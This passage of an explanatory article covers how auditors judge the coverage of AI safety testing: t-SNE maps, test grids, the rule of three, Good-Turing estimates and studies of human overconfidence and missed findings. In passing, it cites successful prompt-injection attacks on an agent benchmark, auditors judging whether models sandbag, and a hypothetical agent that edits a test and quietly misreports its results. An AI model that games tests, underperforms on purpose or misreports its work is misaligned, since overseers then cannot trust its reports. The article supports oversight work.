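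Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. This matters for audits because the worst action in a collection may be unlike anything else in it. Hodoscope may rank such an action too low because its ranking relies on distances on a t-SNE map.

The maps are still useful. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE shows clusters that are well separated in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers, and both t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters that matched real topics, such as video games and mathematics. Methods that try to preserve overall distances or variation produced a blur. The researchers recommend using maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by other means. An auditor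 who sees a distinct cluster therefore has good reason to read some of its transcripts.

### Searching for gaps before flattening

Projection methods remove empty space to pack the points together, so *Into the Void*, by Zhang, Estro and colleagues, recommends looking for gaps in the original space. Their software, GapMiner, starts from a random position and repeatedly finds the nearest known points. Very close points push the search away and more distant ones pull it back, much like the forces between molecules. The search tends to settle in a gap surrounded by data. A separate view then shows the gap's neighbours at their true distances from it, and the user can adjust the position before testing it.

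GapMiner's example data describe computer storage, with settings such as the size and speed of each device. A new combination of those settings usually describes something an engineer could build, but a gap between embeddings may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Amplio's "empty spaces" have the same problem.

Searching the original space also doesn't provide a useful percentage. Zhang and colleagues point out that four settings with 50 levels each allow 6.25 million combinations, so 10,000 tests cover 0.16% of them. If an auditor divided each of 768 numbers into just "high" and "low", the number of combinations would have 232 digits. No set of tests could cover a noticeable share of them, and most of the combinations probably don't correspond to any text. The search is therefore more useful for choosing the next test than for measuring coverage.

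*Explainable Mapper*, by Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, avoids blank areas by drawing a graph with a node for each cluster of embeddings and a line between clusters that share members. The graph may show relationships that a flat map distorts, but it has no node for data nobody has collected.

### What clean tests rule out

A filled cell often means that someone ran tests there and found no failures. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

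(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If it were any higher, 3,000 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The rule is a poor approximation for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

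| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Failures in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4.5 million |
| 40 | 7.2% | 720,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 10 |

A cell that a display colours green after five clean tests may still have a failure rate of nearly one half. Spreading 3,000 tests evenly over 24 cells gives 125 per cell, and a cell that passes all 125 could still have a failure rate of about 2.4%.

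The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 ideas with ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of an idea alike, the auditor has only 300 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Missed failures also raise the limit. If an LLM judge detects 80% of failures, a rough correction is to divide the limit by 0.8, which gives about 0.125% for 3,000 independent tests with no detected failures.

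Most importantly, the limit applies only to cases like those sampled. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna without extra defences on 40 cases from AgentDojo, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then had a language model rewrite each case to give it a chosen combination of three properties. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded (17.5%), well above the 7.2% upper limit calculated from the first 40 tests. If rewriting made no difference, seven changed outcomes would all go in the same direction only 2 times in 128.

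The two results are consistent because the new cases were of a different kind. The researchers had also chosen this model partly because it did so well on the original cases, so the clean result is less informative than 40 fresh tests would have been.

### Estimating what nobody has found

When tests do find failures, an auditor may want to know how many kinds remain undiscovered. Good-Turing estimation, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers a related question. It estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind:

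chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds found exactly once ÷ total number of finds.

If 40 of an auditor's 500 finds are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next find will be of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. This is because, if the auditor removed one of the 500 at random, there would be an 8% chance that the other 499 included none of its kind, and the removed find would then be new to someone who had seen only the rest.

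The 8% is a share of future finds, so the auditor can't work out from it how many kinds are missing. It could represent one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones. It also doesn't measure severity, so the missing kinds might include the worst failure.

Like coverage, the estimate depends on the categories. The estimated chance of finding a new kind is 100% if every find gets its own category and zero if all finds share one. Inconsistent names also distort the estimate. Iyer and colleagues found one attack method under 29 different names, and merging such duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 groups. An auditor who skipped that step would count some familiar failures as unique and overestimate the chance of finding a new kind.

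### Red-teamers don't sample at random

Both estimates assume that each test is a random draw from the same set of cases. Red-teamers instead use each result to decide what to try next. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that people with limited time sometimes kept attacking the areas where success was easy. More complex risks may have gone untested.

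This can make a Good-Turing estimate meaningless. Suppose the auditor with 500 finds follows up each of the 40 unique ones by writing a successful variation. There are now 540 finds and none is the only one of its kind, so the estimate drops from 8% to zero, even though the auditor has learned nothing about undiscovered kinds. A red-teamer who moves on as soon as an attack works produces many unique finds, which can make the estimate too high for ordinary use.

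The rule of three has a similar problem. A skilled attacker's 3,000 failed attempts in one category are probably better evidence about that category than 3,000 ordinary prompts would be. But they provide no evidence about other categories, and no simple formula converts them into a failure rate for ordinary users. If developers fix flaws during the exercise, the earlier and later tests are also of different systems.

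An auditor can budget separately for red-teamers to pursue whatever looks promising and for a random sample chosen before anyone looks at the results. The sample should be random rather than evenly spaced over a map, since even spacing did worse than random order in the Hodoscope tests. If the sample comes from logs of real use, the rule of three applies to that use as long as people keep using the system the same way.

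A low failure rate among ordinary users offers limited protection against attackers. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed shared successful prompts online, so a failure that one person in a million finds can quickly become common.

### What a grid reveals

Despite these problems, a coverage grid can show gaps that the number of tests doesn't. The three benchmarks in Iyer and colleagues' audit contain 510 behaviours, 1,054 cases and 629 cases, but one row and one column of the grid are completely empty. The researchers added three more well-known benchmarks and didn't fill any new cells. Someone who saw only the number of tests would have thought that coverage had improved.

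An empty cell in a grid is more useful than a blank area on a map because it has a name. A team can write a test for it, decide it doesn't apply to their product, or admit they haven't covered it. Categories can also come from reasoning about how a system might fail. Iyer and colleagues included 106 types that none of their papers mentioned, so a grid can include things people haven't tried yet, as long as its designers thought of them.

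A stated scheme also helped Chang and colleagues find failures, since they chose a combination of properties and generated cases to match it. Random new prompts might also have exposed some failures, but the researchers did not make that comparison. They want benchmark designers to report which categories and combinations they test, what they left out on purpose, and what they couldn't determine.

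### What to state beside the picture

A viewer can judge a coverage display only with information that the picture itself usually leaves out.

| Information | Why a viewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The full list of categories, who wrote it and what it excludes | The percentage depends on the denominator |
| The number of independent tests in each cell, and how many make it count as covered | A cell may turn green after five tests |
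| Whether the tests are a random sample, and from what | The rule of three and Good-Turing estimation need random samples |
| Who or what judged the results, and the measured error rates | Missed failures look like clean tests |
| The version of the system and its safeguards | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
| For a map, the projection method, its settings and how many neighbours it preserves | Neighbouring dots may be unrelated |

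The last item is easy to calculate. For each dot, the software finds the ten nearest items in the original space and counts how many are also among the ten nearest on the map. If the average is three, the map preserves 30% of neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting this figure when a map is important to an argument, though they note that nobody knows what score is good enough. They also advise removing the scales from the axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps, because scales suggest that distances are measurable. A tool for auditors could also list a dot's true nearest neighbours from the original space when someone clicks on it.

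A grid can show a short label instead of a green square, such as "125 random conversations from September, no failures found, judge detects about 80% of failures, failure rate up to 3%." The 3% is 3 ÷ (125 × 0.8), which is the rule of three corrected for failures the judge misses.

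## Experiments on workload, trust and overconfidence

A label beside a picture only helps if it changes what an auditor believes about the tests. Researchers can measure that belief by planting failures in a set of transcripts, letting an auditor search, and asking what share of the failures the auditor thinks they have found:

overconfidence about coverage = believed share found − actual share found.

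An auditor who finds 6 of 10 planted failures but believes they have found 90% is overconfident by 30 points. One who finds 3 and believes they have found 30% has found fewer but is perfectly calibrated, and knows that most of the failures remain to be found. By this measure, the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were overconfident by at least 55 points (75 − 20). Researchers who average these errors across several people should use absolute values, so that an auditor who is 30 points too confident and one who is 30 points too doubtful don't cancel out.

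In the experiments with AI systems described so far, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each verdict, and the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game estimated the chance that each model was sandbagging. Neither team asked people what share of the failures they thought they had found. The worry that displays make AI auditors overconfident about coverage is therefore largely inferred from other tasks, such as pricing apartments and reading medical images.

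### Charts that people take at face value

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a data set, a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, and charts of how the model uses each piece of information. The researchers had built in six issues of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, they had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Each participant answered a question related to each issue.

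| Issue | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994, possibly unsuitable for use today | 10 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 issues each. That figure may overstate their performance, because the questions about the last two issues nearly revealed them. One was whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The 11 participants noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%, even though the questions pointed them to the right column each time and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

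The participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This is close to the overconfidence that matters in an audit, but the rating can't be compared directly with the 25% because participants rated their understanding of the charts, not the share of the issues they had found. Everyone also had charts, so the study can't show whether people would have been less confident, or noticed more, without them.

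A follow-up survey included 197 people who had experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the information that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about the model or the tool, and they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

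The survey also included the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which showed no significant difference in workload with the rearranged charts. A display can therefore be easy to use even when it is wrong, which limits what an auditor can conclude from AgentGUI's better workload ratings, although people in that experiment also answered more accurately.

Workload was more informative when Kaur and colleagues compared two charting tools, because people read charts more accurately and felt surer of their understanding with the tool they reported as less work. Across all 197 people, the correlation between this confidence and accuracy was 0.49, so one accounts for about 24% of the variation in the other, and confidence was a partial guide to whether people had read a chart correctly. An audit requires more than reading charts correctly, though, because someone can do that and still accept a suspicious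 result, as one participant did with the spike at 38.

Safety auditors may do better than these data scientists because their job is to look for faults, not to deploy a model. Participants with more machine-learning experience also gave lower deployment ratings. But an auditor who opens a feature dashboard or a map of transcripts usually has no question to show them where to look. The tendency to explain away an odd pattern probably carries over to auditors, but the 25% detection rate does not. A later paper, Kaur et al. (2024), cites several studies of practitioners and lay people that also found that people misused such tools and trusted them too much.

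*Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) reports a large online study with charts about Covid and crop disease, which found that complex charts can lower trust. When asked to explain their trust, some participants mentioned how complete the data seemed, and one said that a chart "shows a pretty big picture". A crowded map of transcripts might therefore lower or raise an auditor's trust, depending on whether they notice its complexity or its apparent completeness.

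People also like displays that show uncertainty. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed 15 students and engineers who had tried three displays of an image classifier's guesses. All 15 found the display with probabilities the most helpful for judging how accurate the classifier was. The paper doesn't report whether it improved their judgments. Participants were also more forgiving of plausible errors, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. An auditor with the same habit would be too lenient with an AI system whose failures look reasonable, and those failures may be the most important to catch.

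### Seeing how a model works

Many researchers expect access to a model's internals to make auditors better at finding rare, serious errors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this prediction and adds that transparency helps ordinary users trust a system to the right degree. The largest experiments on the general idea found the opposite in one important respect.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people predicted apartment prices, mostly with the help of a simple model. Some people saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw how it had calculated the price, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For most apartments, everyone saw the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

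The model greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its rule added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, though few buyers would pay that much for them. In the first experiment, people who saw the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though the calculation gave them everything they needed to spot the problem.

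| Experiment | People | Conditions | Did seeing the calculation make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | Yes |
| 4 | 403 | Warning about unusual apartments | No significant difference |

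Seeing the calculation did make people much better at guessing what a model with only two inputs would predict. An interface designer who tested only that kind of understanding would have judged the display a success.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a warning that directed attention to the combination removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. But the researchers measured neither attention nor workload, so overload is only a likely explanation. The evidence on confidence is weaker still. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the simple, visible model than in a hidden one with eight inputs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no significant difference.

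The lesson for auditors is probably that a dashboard with hundreds of features might distract them from a strange line in the transcript. The effect may not be the same size for them, because the participants were untrained online workers with a few minutes' practice, while an auditor can investigate a model for days. The researchers also point out that visible rules make it easier to predict where a model will fail, and they used the bathroom rule this way to design the unusual apartments.

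### Advice, warnings and first judgments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The apartment experiments show both the benefit of advice and the harm from this bias. People with a model predicted the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one. But they did worse than people without one on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, because they corrected only part of its error.

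The same thing could happen with an LLM judge. Its labels may improve an auditor's average accuracy while making the auditor less accurate on the unusual transcripts that the judge gets wrong. The *Vipera* participants who trusted wrong image labels had this problem. An average accuracy score would not show this, so a test of an auditing tool should report people's accuracy separately for cases where the judge is right and cases where it is wrong.

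One remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. In the third apartment experiment, participants priced all 12 apartments before they knew there would be a model. Later they saw its predictions beside their own estimates, which they could revise. People who saw the model's calculation were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or to see the model first. They compared the result with earlier experiments, which differed in other ways, such as asking people to guess the model's prediction.

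The timing of the first judgment matters too. In a pilot study, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the simple model's calculation soon began to make first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen, presumably because they had learned its rules. An auditor who alternates between their own judgments and an LLM judge's labels might similarly learn to predict the labels, which would make their later judgments less independent. Judging a whole batch before opening any labels would avoid this.

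The third experiment also used a measure that could help auditing teams see how much they depend on a judge:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

Suppose an auditor first estimates a 20% chance that an agent cheated, the judge's estimate is 80%, and the auditor settles on 65%. The weight is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, so the auditor has moved three-quarters of the way to the judge's estimate. If the average weight is as high for the judge's wrong labels as for its right ones, the auditor isn't telling them apart. In the apartment experiment, the weight did not differ significantly between a simple, visible model and a complex, hidden one. Whether people thought the advice came from a model or a human expert also made no significant difference.

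Judging first takes time because someone has to read every item in full before the machine can help. That is feasible for 50 transcripts, but METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long ones and could have done it only for a small sample.

The other remedy in these experiments was a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. It moved people further from the model's inflated prices, whether or not they could see how the model calculated them. But the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments themselves, and both warnings each person saw were correct. A warning system for transcripts would need software to recognize unusual cases, and that software would sometimes be wrong. The experiment does not show whether people keep paying attention after many false warnings, or whether they check cases without a warning less carefully.

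### Patterns that arise by chance

A display that lets people make many comparisons quickly also gives them many chances to be misled by noise. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), using artificial data so that they knew which patterns were real. Participants explored the data in a visual tool and reported any observations they considered reliable. More than 60% of the reported observations were false.

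The mechanism needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a chatbot on 10 topics, and the versions are in fact equally safe. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a convincing difference by luck, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 topics at the 5% significance level, and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. An interactive map makes it easy to compare far more than 20 topics, and the auditor may not think of each glance as a test.

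A rate of 60% doesn't require unusual carelessness. In another invented example, an auditor looks at 100 possible patterns, of which 10 are real, and spots 8 of the real ones. If one in five of the 90 chance patterns also looks convincing, the auditor reports 18 false patterns and 8 true ones, so 69% of the reports are false. A stricter auditor who spots the same 8 but accepts only one chance pattern in 20 makes 4.5 false reports on average, or 36% of the total. The false share is high in both cases because real patterns are rare.

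Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, tested whether people do better when the display shows uncertainty and they lose points for mistakes. The 180 online participants saw 12 to 20 small charts at a time. Each chart showed data from 20 of the 200 stores in a sales region, and participants had to decide whether the whole region was profitable. One group saw a dot for each sampled store, another saw the average with an interval around it, and the last saw a curve of the likely values of the average.

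With the intervals, 39% of the regions that people marked as profitable were false discoveries, compared with 34% with the curves. People who saw only dots did worse than a simple statistical rule that ignores the number of comparisons, which had a false discovery rate of about 45%. The scoring system encouraged people to keep the rate to 25%, but they exceeded it even with the better displays. Those displays also had a drawback, since people who made fewer false discoveries found fewer of the truly profitable regions.

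People didn't become noticeably stricter when the screen showed more charts. When describing their strategies, only 2 of the 180 mentioned taking the number of charts into account in advance. More became cautious after losing points, but auditors rarely get such quick feedback.

The fall from 60% to 34% cannot be attributed to showing uncertainty, because the two experiments differed in their tasks, participants and rewards. Sarma and colleagues also cite a study by Battle and Heer in which people answered focused questions with a commercial charting tool and were wrong at most 25% of the time. Battle and Heer suggested that their participants' skill with data and the narrower questions might explain the lower rate.

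How much this problem affects an audit depends on the claim. If an auditor clicks on a red patch and reads a transcript in which the agent clearly deletes a user's files, that failure is real however many patches the auditor looked at first. General claims, such as "the new model deletes files more often when the user is rude", are riskier because they may rest on a chance cluster. A high rate of false leads is also tolerable if checking each one takes a minute and missing a real failure would be serious. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that the 60% can't be called good or bad until someone has stated how serious each kind of mistake would be.

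A team can guard against chance patterns by looking for patterns in one half of its transcripts and testing them on the other half. In the example with 26 reports, suppose 5% of the false patterns and 80% of the true ones pass this test. On average, about one false and six true patterns remain, so the false share falls from 69% to 12%, but the team loses one or two true patterns. The loss could be greater for rare failures, because a problem that appears in only two transcripts may be absent from one half.

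Zgraggen and colleagues found that analysts can get similar results without separate data by using a statistical correction that accounts for every comparison they made, including those that led to nothing. It is hard to remember every comparison. Interactive software could record which views an auditor opened, but it would still have to infer what the auditor was comparing in each one.

The person using the display may also want a particular answer. In a questionnaire by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, one respondent warned that people who steer a model's training with a visual tool might "fish" for the results they want. A red-teamer whose team hopes to show that a safety update worked could do the same by changing filters until the chart looks more favorable.

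### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when they have already found another in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search. Psychologists have reproduced it in simple laboratory tasks and call it subsequent search misses. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

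The original explanation was that people feel satisfied and stop too early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues published new evidence for it in *Satisfaction of search* (August 2026). They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had three versions, one with a face that stood out from the trees, one with a face that blended in and one with both. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph.

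Participants had an average of 30 seconds per image and decided for themselves when to stop. Both 60 members of the public and a smaller group of working radiologists found the hard-to-see face less often when the same photograph also contained an obvious one. The effect was largest among people who stopped searching soonest after finding the obvious face. Since people chose their own search times, a general lack of care could partly explain the link between stopping early and missing the second face. But Adamo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which search time still predicted misses after the researchers accounted for how well people sustained their attention.

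Some researchers doubt that the effect is as large as older studies suggest. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that the usual calculation is biased. When they corrected it, the modest effects in two of their own data sets were no longer significant.

The calculation alone can create this effect. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of finding each target, whether or not they find the other. In images with two targets, they find both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and at least one 96% of the time. Among the images where they find at least one, they find the other in 67% (64 ÷ 96). This is lower than 80%, although finding one target had no effect on the search for the other. Hollingworth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how often people found the same hard-to-see face with and without an obvious one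 in the picture.

Early stopping is also only part of the explanation. Finding one target may prepare people to look for others like it. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage check in which people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first. The first target may also keep taking up attention and memory after people find it. In another experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen.

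Each explanation suggests a different change to an auditing tool. If auditors stop too early, the tool could ask them to finish reading the transcript before writing up a finding. If they look only for failures like the first one, a colleague could search for a different kind. If the first finding occupies their attention, the display could hide it after they record it, though this would remove context they may need.

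The closest parallel in auditing is a transcript with two problems, such as an agent openly editing a test and, 200 steps later, quietly misreporting its results. Red highlighting could make the edited test the equivalent of the obvious face. The parallel is weaker for a whole audit, which lasts days and involves thousands of separate records. The auditor also has a reason to keep looking after finding one problem, whereas a radiologist may already have enough to send the patient for more tests.

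Telling people to expect more may not help. In *Great expectations*, researchers gave searchers instructions that raised or lowered their expectations. People with low expectations found both targets in 56% of the images that had two, and people with high expectations did so in 53%, not a significant difference. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a guide for radiologists, recommends surveying the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main finding. An auditor could similarly skim the whole transcript before opening the highlighted steps. This advice is sensible, but it is a recommendation, not a measured effect.

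### Showing what nobody has examined

A display that marks which items the auditor has opened, as one of the JailbreakHunter experts requested, might also reduce early stopping. If opened dots turned grey, an auditor who felt finished could see that, for example, 940 of 1,000 transcripts were still unread. The experiments above did not test whether this makes people search longer or judge their coverage better.

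Research on radiologists suggests that people can look at a problem without recognizing it. Hollingworth and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which radiologists looked at an abnormality for about as long whether or not the image contained a more obvious one. Similarly, an auditor could open a transcript and miss the problem in it, and a history of opened transcripts would still mark it as examined. Because the greyed-out dots show only which transcripts the auditor has opened, they could make the auditor more confident about coverage without good reason.

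Total reading time can hide changes in how readers divide their attention. In a study of chest scans, radiologists spent an average of 9 seconds longer on the part of a scan that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, but their total time did not differ significantly. A tool that recorded only an auditor's total time on a transcript would miss a similar shift. It would need to record time on each part, and even then it couldn't distinguish careful reading from a transcript left open on the screen.

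Marking unread items may also encourage auditors to spread their attention evenly over a map instead of reading a random sample. Software could pick the sample for them, but reading the extra transcripts would leave less time for promising leads.

Planted failures would check coverage more directly, because the team knows how many there are. But people search differently when failures are common. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people detected about 93% of targets when half of the cases contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. In a set of 10,000 transcripts with 100 failures, auditors would miss 7 at the higher detection rate and 30 at the lower one.

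A practice exercise can therefore create the overconfidence it is supposed to measure. If half of the practice transcripts contain a planted failure, an auditor may correctly learn that they catch 93% of the failures. If they then assume the same rate in a real audit where 1% of transcripts contain a failure, and their detection rate falls as it did in the experiment, they will be overconfident by 23 percentage points. Planting failures at a realistic rate avoids this but makes the exercise longer, since at 1% an auditor has to read about 1,000 transcripts to encounter 10 failures.
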